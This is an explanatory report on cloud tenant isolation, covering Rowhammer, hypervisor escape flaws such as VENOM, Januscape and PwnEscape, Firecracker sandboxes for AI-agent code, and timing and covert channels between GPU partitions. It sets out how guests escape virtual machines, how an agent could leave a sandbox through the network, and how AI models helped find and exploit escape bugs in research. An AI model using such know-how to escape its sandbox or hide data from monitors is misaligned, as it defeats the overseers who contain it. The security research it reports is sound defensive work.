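PRAC slows memory even when nobody is attacking. *PVAC* (2026) traces this to the counter, which the chip must read, increment and write back every time a row closes. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) puts the average slowdown at 8.4% and proposes defences in the memory controller that don't slow ordinary programs. Under attack, one of these defences slows the system by 4.3%.

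PRAC was still optional for DDR5 in August 2026, when *From Fleet to Lab* appeared, and it is unclear how many modules on sale include it, if any. According to the paper, DDR5 modules may remain in use for another decade, so even if every new module had PRAC, many servers could run without it for years.

### Access rules in vulnerable memory

Page tables protect one tenant from another only if they keep the values that the operating system or hypervisor wrote. The hypervisor's own translation tables and the IOMMU's are also in main memory, so Rowhammer can change permissions that the hypervisor set correctly. Machine-checked proofs like seL4's don't remove this risk, because they assume that the hardware works as specified.

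Seaborn and Dullien also showed that a bit flip can make a program unsafe after it has passed a security check. Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted programs, inspected their instructions before running them. A later flip could turn a safe jump into one that escaped the system's restrictions, and their attack could exploit 13% of the possible flips. Razavi and colleagues recommend checking sensitive data immediately before use. This adds little work for a login key, which a server reads only occasionally, but a processor reads page tables too often for software to check each entry first.

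A hypervisor could instead keep each tenant's data and its own tables in rows far enough apart. It would need to know how addresses correspond to rows, which processor makers don't always publish, and would have to leave some memory unused. In 2020, Frigo and colleagues described the software defences proposed until then as complex, expensive or incomplete, and said nobody used them in practice.

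Cloud customers usually can't see which memory modules a host contains. They could run a Rowhammer test, but Seaborn and Dullien point out that passing one doesn't prove a machine is safe, though a test can show that it is vulnerable. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) studies how a machine could report Rowhammer to remote users. Until such reports are common, customers depend on the provider to say which protections the memory has, whether tenants' pages are ever merged, and what happens when ECC reports errors. VUSec advises cloud providers to make sure their systems respond safely to those errors, since ECCploit causes a series of correctable bit flips before one that ECC misses.

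## Escapes from virtual machines through hypervisor bugs

A hypervisor bug is an ordinary programming mistake in the code that enforces an access policy. The policy is right, for example that a guest may write only to its own memory, but a guest can use the mistake to violate it. By contrast, Rowhammer can change a rule after the hypervisor has written it correctly, and the cache, Meltdown and Spectre attacks get information from the processor while the software works as intended.

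An attacker with such a bug may gain control of the host and every guest on it, and doesn't have to work out secrets from noisy timings. Developers can usually fix the mistake with a small change that barely slows the machine, but finding it before an attacker does is harder. Three of the best-known bugs had been in widely used code for about 11, 16 and 18 years when researchers disclosed them.

### Where a guest meets the host

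Most of a guest's instructions run directly on the processor. The hypervisor takes over when the guest does something that the hardware can't complete alone, and must then process input that an attacker may have chosen. The hypervisor's attack surface is all the code that such input can reach.

Much of a hypervisor's attack surface is in its emulated devices. The guest sends commands to what looks like hardware, and a program on the host interprets them. QEMU, which does this for many KVM guests, can emulate a wide range of devices, some of them decades old.

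The hypervisor also maintains the second layer of address translation, and must update it whenever the host moves or reclaims memory. This is more complicated with nested virtualisation, where a customer runs another hypervisor inside a guest. The outer hypervisor must then emulate the processor's virtualisation features and track a third layer of addresses. Guests can also make direct requests to the host, for example to share a folder.

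A guest's input often reaches host code outside the hypervisor. When a guest sends a network packet, the host's kernel may filter it, split it and pass it on. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo describes an escape through this code and points out that a guest interacts with an entire host operating system, including its packet filters and memory allocators.

### VENOM and the virtual floppy drive

In May 2015, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller. QEMU included the controller by default, though hardly any cloud customers needed a floppy disk, and the Xen and VirtualBox hypervisors used the same code.

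The controller kept incoming commands in a 512-byte buffer. It was supposed to return to the start of the buffer after each command, but for two commands it didn't do so immediately. A guest could therefore keep sending data past the end of the buffer and overwrite other parts of QEMU's memory. An attacker who chose that data carefully might be able to run code on the host as part of QEMU.

Removing the floppy drive from a guest's configuration didn't reliably help, because a separate bug in Xen and QEMU left the controller's code active. The flaw in that code dated from 2004. CrowdStrike knew of no attacks that had used it, and VMware's and Microsoft's hypervisors used their own device code, which didn't have the flaw.

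QEMU runs as an ordinary process, so an attacker who controls it does not yet control the host's kernel. If the provider has restricted that process well, the attacker needs another bug to get out of it.

### The ESXi flaws that attackers used

Attackers had such a combination for ESXi, VMware's hypervisor for servers. On 4 March 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, released fixes for three flaws that Microsoft's threat researchers had reported. Broadcom said it had information suggesting that attackers had already exploited the flaws.

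ESXi gives each virtual machine a process on the host and confines that process to a sandbox. A flaw in a file-sharing feature let an administrator of a guest read some of the process's memory, which can reveal the randomized addresses of its code and data. A second flaw, in a communication channel between guest and host, let the administrator write outside a buffer and run code in the process. A third let code in the process write to ESXi's kernel and escape the sandbox. An attacker with administrator access to one guest could combine the three flaws to take control of the host.

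The flaw in the communication channel came from checking a value and using it later, when the value might have changed. The same kind of mistake has appeared in far newer software.

All of this required administrator rights inside a guest. Customers of a public cloud already have these rights on the machines they rent, but an intruder in a company's own data centre first has to take over one of the company's virtual machines.

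Broadcom's advisory didn't identify the attackers or their victims, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are. It is still stronger evidence of real use than anything public about Spectre or cache-timing attacks between cloud customers, and it suggests that capable attackers find software bugs more practical than side channels.

### Januscape and the third layer of addresses

In July 2026, a researcher named Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw in KVM's handling of memory for nested guests. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026), a warning to the university's administrators, dates the flaw to version 2.6.36 of the Linux kernel, released about 16 years earlier. Someone with root access to a guest could use it to run commands on the host, potentially as root.

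Suppose a customer runs a hypervisor inside a guest, and that hypervisor runs an inner guest. The customer's hypervisor maps the inner guest's frame 3 to its own frame 7, and KVM maps the customer's frame 7 to the host's frame 1,200. The processor can perform only two layers of translation, and it needs one of them for the inner guest's own page tables. KVM therefore combines the other two steps in a shadow page table, which maps frame 3 directly to frame 1,200. Corgea, a security company, notes that KVM has to do this in software.

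KVM also keeps a reverse record, which lists the shadow entries that refer to each of the customer's frames. If the host takes back frame 7, KVM can use this record to find and delete the entries for that frame.

Januscape was a bug in how KVM kept these records. Red Hat's *Bug 2497033 (CVE-2026-53359)* (2026) explains that KVM could reuse a page of shadow entries without checking that it was the right kind. KVM then recorded a new entry under one frame number and later tried to remove that record under a different one.

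For example, suppose KVM treats a shadow page as describing a contiguous block of frames starting at 512, so that entry 5 should refer to frame 512 + 5 = 517. If entry 5 really refers to frame 7, KVM stores a record under frame 7 but looks for it under frame 517 when it removes the entry. The record under frame 7 remains and points into a shadow page that KVM later frees. When KVM next operates on frame 7, it follows the old record into memory that may now hold something else.

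Programmers call this a use-after-free. It often causes only a crash, but an attacker who can influence what fills the freed memory may be able to use it to take control of the program, which in this case was the host's kernel.

Developers had already fixed a mismatch in frame numbers in the same code, but the fix left a similar flaw in place, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute. Roy's *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (2026) announced a related bug in March, which two Amazon engineers had found by fuzzing, or running software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It too could be exploited from guests with nested virtualisation.

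Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports a $250,000 reward for Januscape, well above what Google had paid for L1TF Reloaded. UW–Madison knew of no attacks when it issued its warning, but code demonstrating the flaw was already public.

The flaw affected hosts with Intel or AMD processors, but only if they offered nested virtualisation to untrusted guests. A provider that had turned the feature off for customers who didn't need it had prevented them from exploiting the bug before anyone knew about it.

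Kim had disclosed another KVM escape, ITScape, a month earlier. The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* calls it the first public escape from a KVM guest on Arm processors. ITScape exploited a timing error and a use-after-free in the code that imitates an interrupt controller, which signals the processor when a device needs attention. That code runs inside the host's kernel, so the attacker didn't have to escape a restricted process first. Antipov's *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (2026) says a guest could use ITScape to gain the host kernel's privileges.

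### How Firecracker limits what a guest can reach

Amazon built Firecracker to run many small virtual machines, or microVMs, for customers whose programs often run for only seconds. Firecracker still relies on KVM for the processor and memory, but it replaces QEMU with a much smaller program. Each microVM gets a few simple devices, mainly a disk, a network card and a serial port. It has no floppy controller, the device where QEMU had the VENOM bug. In 2020, Firecracker's designers put it at about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU. They wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

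Firecracker also has a defense in case an attacker takes over this small program. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) describes the jailer, a separate program that starts each Firecracker process. The jailer restricts the process's view of the host's files and other processes, limits the resources it can use, and gives up root privileges before Firecracker starts. An attacker who escaped from the guest into Firecracker would therefore have few privileges on the host.

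The jailer itself needs root privileges to set this up. In 2026 its developers fixed a flaw, affecting only Arm machines, in which the jailer wrote a file and then changed its owner without checking either time that the path led to the intended file. antiTree warns that this pattern can let an attacker redirect a privileged program to a file the attacker chooses. Such a bug could weaken the barrier that Firecracker relies on after a guest escapes its virtual machine, but it wouldn't let the guest escape by itself.

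Several companies now use Firecracker to run code written by AI agents. Vercel (2026), a cloud company, runs each customer's sandbox in its own microVM on servers rented from Amazon. Each microVM contains a Linux container for developers' convenience, but Vercel treats only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes that everything inside it is hostile, including the guest's kernel.

Vercel also filters each sandbox's network traffic on the host, where code in the guest can't turn the filter off. It points out that an agent doesn't have to escape from its virtual machine if it can get out through the network. For two weeks from 18 August 2026, Vercel offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking either the virtual machine's isolation or the network filter.

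### What Vercel confirmed

Within three days, Yibelo and colleagues at the security firm pwn.ai had found a flaw that let a guest read the host's memory. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, who confirmed the finding on 3 October, described the flaw as previously unknown and wrongly placed it in KVM. *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), an advisory from the makers of the AlmaLinux distribution, places the bug in the host kernel's ordinary networking code.

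Network packets carry checksums, numbers that let the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can leave a checksum unfinished and tell the host where in the packet to write it. The host followed that instruction without checking it against the packet's layout. A guest could therefore make the host overwrite the packet's header with the checksum after the host had already read the header and acted on it.

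In AlmaLinux's example, the header's length field changes from 5 to 15. The field counts units of four bytes, so the host now treats a 20-byte header as 60 bytes long, and code that later handles the packet uses this false length. As with the ESXi communication channel, the software used a value that could change after being checked.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), drawing on Vercel's report on the challenge, describes how the researchers demonstrated the memory leak on Vercel's live service. Each packet could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory, for as long as the guest kept sending packets. VMScape leaked 32 bytes per second, so a guest sending 1,000 packets a second would receive data about 1,000 times as fast. According to Vercel, none of the researchers who took part demonstrated access to customer data,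 such as stored files or secrets.

The researchers got the more serious results on their own machines, which they had set up to match Vercel's. Two packets crashed a host and every sandbox on it. The researchers also ran code as root on a host, and in November they published an account of doing so from a Firecracker microVM. In Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape*, the guest uses the kernel flaw to take over the Firecracker process that manages it. Vercel has confirmed the leak on its service, but nobody has shown a complete takeover of a provider's production host.

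The vulnerable code dates from 2008 and 2010 and was in every kernel that AlmaLinux had released. The researchers found no misconfiguration at Vercel and considered its sandbox better protected than the industry norm. Other providers that run customers' virtual machines on Linux hosts may have had the same flaw, depending on how their hosts handle guests' packets. Yibelo credits Vercel with identifying and warning other affected providers before the details became public.

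The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks. It describes the first fix as deliberately partial because the fix checks the guest's instruction at five places in the networking code but not at every point where packets enter the kernel. On 16 October, a day after that article, AlmaLinux had released patched kernels only for testing. Providers that waited for the finished version had to run vulnerable hosts while attackers could study the fix.

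AI models now help researchers find such bugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis behind PwnEscape. *MAD Bugs*, by the security firm Calif, describes how Claude found and exploited a bug in an emulated graphics device to escape from QEMU.

### Small hypervisors and memory-safe languages

Firecracker was designed to remove unnecessary devices and limit the damage from a bug in the rest, and PwnEscape doesn't show that this design failed. QEMU's graphics device and floppy controller have both contained serious bugs, and Firecracker has neither device. In a September 2026 experiment that Antipov describes, an AI agent found ways to escape from QEMU and KVM but couldn't complete an escape from Firecracker.

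Even with devices removed, a small hypervisor built on KVM still depends on the host's kernel, and Januscape, ITScape and PwnEscape were all bugs in kernel code. Google's reward for Januscape may partly explain this pattern, since researchers look for bugs where someone pays for them. The pattern would also be expected if small hypervisors work, because attackers would then have to target the code that remains.

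There is little systematic evidence about how much safer one design is than another. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which compares systems for containing AI-written code, cites two surveys of AI agent security that both noted a lack of detailed measurements of these systems. Counts of known bugs are a poor substitute because they also depend on how long a program has existed and how many people have examined it.

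Memory-safe languages such as Rust would have stopped some of these attacks. In the QEMU bug that Calif describes, the calculated size of an image could exceed the limit of a 32-bit number and wrap around to a small one. QEMU then reserved a small buffer but checked later requests against the image's original, much larger dimensions. An outside library had caught this error until 2023, when QEMU began reserving the memory itself. Rust normally checks each access against the buffer's real length and stops the program if it falls outside. That check would have crashed the attacker's virtual machine and kept the host safe, and it would also have stopped VENOM.

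A programming language can't catch every mistake, however. PwnEscape overwrites a packet's header by writing inside the packet, so a check on the buffer's length wouldn't stop it, though it might have stopped the memory leak that followed. The jailer's flaw was in code written in Rust, which doesn't check whether a file path is trustworthy. Januscape involved code that manages page tables directly, and a Rust version of that code would probably need sections where programmers turn off some of the compiler's checks.

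Most of the Linux kernel is also in C, including KVM and the networking code that contained PwnEscape. Writing a small hypervisor in Rust is practical, as Amazon did with Firecracker. Rewriting the millions of lines of kernel code beneath it would take far longer and would introduce new mistakes.

A provider today therefore gains more from combining a small hypervisor with a host kernel that does as little as possible for guests, for example by turning off nested virtualisation. It also needs to update all its hosts quickly, since one forgotten server exposes the customers on it. Customers can't check any of this from inside a guest, so a provider that claims each tenant has "its own virtual machine" should also say which parts of the host process that machine's requests and how quickly it patches them.

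### GPU customers separated only by containers

Some AI services use containers as the only barrier between customers. Containers share the host's kernel, so they expose far more shared code to an attacker than virtual machines do. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a bug in the kernel's networking code that could let a user inside a container become root on the host. The bug also bypassed SELinux, a set of extra access rules that many Linux servers use to limit such damage.

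Containers that use GPUs need extra software because a container normally has no access to the host's devices. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes the GPU and the necessary driver files available when a container starts. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with root privileges.

In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. A privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from the container's image, the package that holds the customer's program and files. A malicious image could use them to make the toolkit run the attacker's code as root on the host. Wiz demonstrated the attack with three lines in the file that defines an image.

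The bug in NVIDIA's toolkit was especially dangerous for services that let customers supply their own container images and run several customers' containers on one GPU server. An attacker with root on that server could read or change the other customers' data and models. Dividing the GPU into hardware partitions would not have prevented this, because the bug was in the toolkit, not the GPU. NVIDIA fixed it in toolkit version 1.17.8.

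Wiz advised against relying on containers as the only barrier between customers. If a provider gives each customer a virtual machine and runs the toolkit inside it, the same flaw gives the attacker root only in their own virtual machine, where they may already have it. They would still need a second bug, such as PwnEscape, to reach the host. This setup costs more because each virtual machine needs either a whole GPU or a GPU partition that the provider trusts to isolate customers from each other.

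## Timing leaks between partitions of one GPU

A whole GPU is expensive, and a small AI model may leave most of it idle, so some providers let several customers share one. NVIDIA's strictest method of sharing divides a GPU into partitions with their own compute units and memory. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways for a program in one partition to time its own work and so detect what another partition is doing. These attacks have identified which language model another partition was running and estimated the length of its answers, but none reads the other partition's memory directly.

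### Ways to share a GPU

An NVIDIA GPU normally runs different programs in turns, a method called time-slicing. Each program has the whole GPU for a short time before a hardware scheduler switches to the next. This wastes capacity if a program can't fill the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several programs run at once. However, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) warns against using it for customers who distrust each other, because their programs can interfere with one another.

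NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, vGPU, lets virtual machines share a GPU. A manager program in the hypervisor gives each machine a fixed part of the GPU's memory, and the machines take turns on the compute units. Each machine appears to have its own GPU. According to Jin, Guo and Zhang's *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent rent out virtual machines of this kind.

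MIG, which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the compute units as well. A GPU can have up to seven partitions, or four on some models, and they all run at the same time. A provider can assign each partition to a container or, with vGPU, to a virtual machine.

### What NVIDIA promises for MIG

NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* states that the processors in each partition have "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". It names four parts of that system that MIG divides:

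- the ports of the crossbar, which connects the compute units to memory
- the banks of the second-level (L2) cache
- the memory controllers
- the address buses of the memory chips

The guide adds that, for cloud providers, MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". NVIDIA described the partitions as "isolated and secured at the hardware level" in an earlier article about the A100.

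Dividing these parts prevents many attacks. Two partitions never use the same compute unit, for example, so MIG should block the channel through the read and write circuitry inside each unit. But besides these four parts, the memory system includes hardware that translates addresses and keeps memory operations in order and, on some machines, hardware that selects which data to move closer to the GPU. All the partitions also share one connection to the host. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built channels between MIG partitions through parts outside the compute units, including one that relied on changes in the memory's operating frequency.

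### A shared translation cache

Like CPUs, GPUs use page tables and keep recent address translations in translation lookaside buffers. NVIDIA hadn't published how these buffers worked, so Zhang and colleagues changed entries in a GPU's page tables while a program was running. If the program kept using the old translation, a buffer still held it. By repeating this after other memory accesses, they worked out the size and structure of each buffer.

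All MIG partitions shared the last and largest translation buffer. Programs rarely need this buffer, because the smaller ones before it already cover a lot of memory. But a sender can fill it on purpose, which makes a receiver in another partition wait longer for its own translations. On Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG partitions, this covert channel carried 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% of bits correct. It still carried more than 25 kilobits per second while the tenant whose data was leaking trained a neural network.

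In a preliminary test without a cooperating sender, the researchers also identified which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using, with 100% accuracy. They reported the shared buffer to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received only an acknowledgement when they published.

The finding applied to the first generation of MIG, on GPUs such as the A100. According to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), NVIDIA says it has since closed this channel on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The paper tests the second generation of MIG and focuses mainly on the L2 cache, which NVIDIA lists as divided between partitions.

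### Memory barriers that cross partitions

Gu and colleagues first checked whether the cache on an H100 was divided between partitions. They filled every cache set with data from one partition, then ran a wide range of GPU activities in another. Reading and writing memory in the second partition never evicted data from the first. This rules out Prime+Probe, which needs the attacker and victim to compete for the same sets.

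The researchers found one exception. When a program in any partition closed its connection to the GPU, the GPU emptied the L2 cache of every partition. Programs normally close this connection only when they finish, so the emptying reveals little, but it showed that some operations in one partition still affected the others.

The researchers then ran a program that did almost nothing except count, and used NVIDIA's profiling tool to record its requests to the L2 cache. The tool recorded about 2,000 requests when the other partition was idle and more than 30,000 when that partition repeatedly launched GPU kernels. Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers, which the counting program had not issued.

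A memory barrier is an instruction that makes earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. Programs need barriers when several threads share data and the order of their operations matters. The experiments indicate that the GPU automatically issues barriers when a program launches a kernel, and that each barrier affects the L2 cache in all partitions, even though the partitions hold separate data.

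Cloud customers usually can't use the profiling tool, so an attacker needs to detect the barriers by timing. Ordinary reads became about 0.6% slower on average when a neighbour launched GPU kernels, but individual measurements varied too much to be useful. The researchers got a more reliable signal from a type of read that NVIDIA hasn't documented and that seems to follow stricter ordering rules. These reads slowed by only about 0.7%, or roughly 11 cycles out of 1,570, but their timing was steady enough for the slow ones to stand out.

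Used as a covert channel, this leak carried up to 1.57 kilobits per second after allowing for errors. The sender launched GPU kernels to send a 1 and stayed idle to send a 0. Other tenants' kernels also cause barriers, which the receiver can't distinguish from the sender's. With two more workloads on the GPU, each launching 3,000 kernels per second, the capacity fell by about half, to 0.77 kilobits per second.

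### What GPU kernel launches reveal about a language model

A language model runs as a long series of GPU kernels, each doing one step, such as multiplying two matrices. GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, launched about 19,000 kernels to answer one prompt. Some steps take longer than others, so the gaps between launches form a pattern that depends on the model's design.

Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces from each of 20 language models, using a variety of prompts, and trained a classifier on them. Its F1 score for identifying models, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false identifications, averaged 94.3%. Guessing at random would be right 5% of the time. The classifier can recognise only models it has trained on, so the result shows that an attacker can pick a model from a known list, which is easier than identifying any model a customer might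 use.

The same traces reveal the length of an answer. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is called decode. GPU kernels run longer and launch further apart during prefill than during decode, when the signal is also stronger. The attacker can therefore see when decode begins and work out from its length how many tokens the model produced.

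When GPT-Neo generated answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack found the exact token count 97.4% of the time. GPT-Neo took about 1.8 seconds to generate 31 tokens, or 0.06 seconds per token. An attacker who measures every 0.2 milliseconds gets nearly 300 measurements per token, so the method might still work on a much faster model.

Prompt lengths are harder to measure, because the model processes the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill, and a few extra words barely change how long that takes. The researchers could distinguish GPT-Neo prompts with over 90% accuracy when their lengths differed by about 15 tokens. With Llama 3.2 1B, another small model, prefill was too short for a useful estimate.

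Lengths say something about the task. A long prompt with a short answer is probably a summary, for example, while a short prompt with a long answer suggests that the user asked the model to write something. In smaller tests, the pattern also depended on the content of the input:

- The researchers used an image-recognition model to find objects in 50 traffic-camera pictures. They could tell light traffic from heavy traffic with an F1 score of 83%, because more objects meant more work for the GPU.
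- They ran a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to one of several specialised parts of the network. They could tell 20 prompts of equal length apart with an F1 score of 99%.

The second result is more worrying for privacy, since hiding a prompt's length wouldn't prevent the leak. But the researchers chose those 20 prompts because the model routed them differently, and an attacker can't count on that.

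### Limits of the attack and NVIDIA's response

The length measurements assume that the victim's model handles one request at a time. Large AI services usually process many requests in batches. With batching, an attacker could see when some of the answers finished, but not which prompt each answer belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue that customers who rent a fraction of a GPU usually have light traffic, so single requests are common. This is plausible, but they give no data on how customers use MIG.

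They ran all the experiments on their own machines, and in the main tests the attacker and victim were the only tenants on the GPU. The attacks also worked on the H200, which has the same generation of MIG. On the older A100 and A30, launching a GPU kernel didn't cause barriers that reached other partitions. A cooperating sender could still communicate through barriers on those GPUs, but the attack on language models failed.

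NVIDIA confirmed that it had received the report in July 2025 and asked the researchers to delay publication for three months. It gave no details of any fix for Hopper. It said that Blackwell, the next generation, isolates MIG partitions more strongly and makes the signal harder to separate from noise, but *Behind Bars* includes no tests on Blackwell.

Customers have two defences. They can issue random barriers to hide the pattern, but barriers slow down other memory operations in the same partition much more than in neighbouring ones. A customer who rents a second partition could issue them from there. Programmers can also combine many short GPU kernels into a few long ones, which leaves less of a pattern to observe. This takes a lot of work, and many AI programs depend on NVIDIA libraries whose code customers can't change.

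### PAGE404 and the counters on GH200

The GH200 is an NVIDIA module that joins a 72-core Arm processor to a Hopper GPU through a fast link. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, which helps with models too large for the GPU's own memory. Reading across the link is slower than reading local memory, so the module automatically moves frequently used data to the GPU. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that this mechanism leaks information between MIG partitions.

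The GPU has counters that record how often it reads each 2-megabyte region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the most recently used 64-kilobyte page of that region into the GPU's memory. The researchers worked out that there are 256 counters, arranged in eight sets of 32, so the GPU can track only 512 megabytes at a time. If a program uses a new region whose set has no free counter, the GPU takes one from another region, and that region's count is lost.

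All the partitions share these counters. A receiver and a sender in different partitions can use them to communicate as follows:

1. The receiver reads one of its pages almost enough times to trigger a move, for example 254 times.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough regions to take over all 32 counters in the same set, which erases the receiver's count. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver reads its page the last two times.
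4. If the page moves to the GPU's memory, the receiver's next read is fast, and the bit is 0. If the page stays where it was, the bit is 1.

The receiver then uses a fresh page for the next bit. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second, but the error rate rose to about 5%, because the driver had more pages to move and the receiver had to wait longer for each one.

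The counters can also expose a victim who isn't cooperating. The researchers watched all eight sets for 50 seconds while another partition ran one of ten standard computing workloads, and identified the workload with 94% accuracy. But they had altered the workloads to keep their data in the processor's memory, because the counters don't track data in the GPU's own memory. A customer whose model fits entirely in GPU memory would leave little trace in the counters.

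### Delays in the shared driver

The second leak in PAGE404 comes from software. NVIDIA's vGPU software doesn't support Arm processors, so a GH200 provider can give customers separate partitions only in containers, which share the host's driver. To move a page, the driver goes through several steps in order. Some of these steps use the same work queue as other memory requests, or wait for locks that other operations may be holding. If a neighbour keeps the driver busy, the attacker's pages take longer to move.

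A cooperating sender can use these delays to transmit 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but the message got through in only about half of the runs because the sender couldn't control the delays precisely. The delays are more useful for spying, since they don't depend on where the victim's data is stored. An attacker used them to identify 20 language models with an F1 score of about 94%.

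The researchers also trained a classifier on one GH200 and tested it on another with a different driver version, at the cloud company Lambda. It identified the model correctly 72% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. This test is more realistic because an attacker usually can't train on the victim's own machine. The drop from 94% suggests that part of the earlier accuracy came from features of a particular machine.

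Even a tenant who didn't use the GPU left a pattern, from which the researchers identified 25 programs running on the CPU with an F1 score of up to 89%. They attribute the pattern to a lock that protects a process's memory map, which the driver must read before it can move a page. As they describe it, though, the threads contending for the lock belong to the same process as the page, so the lock doesn't fully explain a leak between two tenants.

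Finally, they estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, counting both the prompt and the answer. They tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with 20 prompts that produced answers of 9 to 128 tokens. The estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average. But the model generated only about three tokens per second, which is very slow. With a faster model, the same timing error would correspond to many more tokens.

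### Whether this is a security issue

NVIDIA acknowledged the PAGE404 findings but told the researchers that it didn't consider the leak a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse and that customers who distrust each other don't share NVLink, the type of link that joins the two halves of a GH200.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack relies on the counters and the driver, and doesn't require the attacker and victim to share a link. They add that on systems with several GH200 modules, tenants could affect each other through the driver even with no physical link in common. Their measurements support this point, since most of the delay came from the driver's software rather than from traffic on the link.

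NVIDIA's argument that the leak is coarse is stronger. The side-channel attacks revealed which program a neighbour was running and roughly how long it took, but did not recover a prompt, a key or a model's weights. The researchers suggest a finer attack as a future direction, in which the attacker's page and the victim's page share one counter, letting the attacker calculate how many times the victim used its page. They say this count would be accurate to within 5%. Even this attack would reveal only how often the victim used a region of memory.

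The reply is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's promise that one client "cannot impact the work" of another. A tenant who takes over a neighbour's counters can stop the neighbour's data moving to faster memory, which affects the neighbour's work even if no information leaks. A company can reasonably decide that a small leak isn't worth fixing, but its customers then need to know that the advertised isolation has exceptions.

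The leak also matters less if a provider already avoids sharing a GH200 between strangers. Providers have good reason to do so, since an attacker who escaped from a container could do far more damage than one using PAGE404. But separating the tenants' drivers would not separate the counters, which are part of the GPU. To fix both leaks, NVIDIA would have to reserve a group of counters for each partition and keep one partition's requests from delaying another's.

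It is also unclear how much vGPU would help if NVIDIA extended it to Arm, because the vGPU manager program on the host would still handle requests from every tenant. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite MIGraine, another 2026 attack, in which page faults leak information between MIG partitions even when each partition belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

### Key theft and model theft

The counter channel in PAGE404 has an estimated capacity of about 7,500 bits per second. This comes from the formula C = R(1 − H(p)), where the raw rate R is 8,500 bits per second, the error rate p is 0.015, and the binary entropy H(p) is about 0.112. The result is only an estimate because the error rate also counts missing and extra bits, while the formula accounts only for flipped bits.

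At 7,500 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 0.03 seconds to send. A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.12 trillion bits, which would take about 4.7 years. The other two channels between MIG partitions give a similar contrast:

| Channel | Bits per second after errors | 256-bit key | 70 billion 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation cache, first-generation MIG | 30,400 | 0.008 seconds | 1.2 years |
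| Memory barriers, H100 | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 23 years |
| Page-migration counters, GH200 | 7,500 | 0.03 seconds | 4.7 years |

Every figure in the table assumes a cooperating sender, which is a program the attacker already has inside the victim's partition that can read the key or the weights, such as a malicious package the victim installed. As with other covert channels, this matters most when that program has no network access. A neighbour without such a program can learn only the patterns that the side-channel attacks reveal.

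Large models are fairly safe from these channels because their weights would take so long to send, but small models are less safe. A model with one billion 16-bit weights, about the size of those in the experiments, would take around 25 days to send at 7,500 bits per second. A provider could try to detect such a long transmission, but would have to do so from the host. MIG gives each partition its own performance counters, so a monitor in the victim's partition probably couldn't detect a receiver in another one.

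### Virtual GPUs and time slices

When tenants take turns on a GPU, one tenant's turn can leave traces that the next can detect. In February 2026, Jin and colleagues presented an attack that uses these traces against virtual GPUs. Using Prime+Probe, the attacker fills the GPU's last translation buffer during its turn, then measures at the start of its next turn how many entries the victim pushed out.

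The researchers tested the attacks on their own server, which they set up to match a Microsoft Azure service, with an NVIDIA A10 GPU shared between virtual machines. The victim used a virtual machine running Windows 11. From another virtual machine, the attacker identified which of 100 websites the victim was visiting with an average accuracy of 91%, and was right every time for 44 of them. The attacker could also work out where an opponent was hiding in the video game Counter-Strike 2, because the GPU did slightly different work for the victim's game when another player moved behind a nearby wall.

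vGPU made the attack easier in one respect. GPU programs normally start at random memory addresses, but under vGPU the researchers found that each program always used the same ones, which made its pattern more regular. NVIDIA concluded that the leak was not a bug and said that newer GPUs would isolate translation buffers better.

Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, measured the length of the victim's turns on the GPU, so an attacker may not need any trace in a cache or buffer. NVIDIA's scheduler limits how long a turn can last, but a program with little to do finishes early. The attacker runs an empty loop that is slightly too long for one turn, so the victim runs in the middle of it. The delay before the loop finishes shows how long the victim used the GPU.

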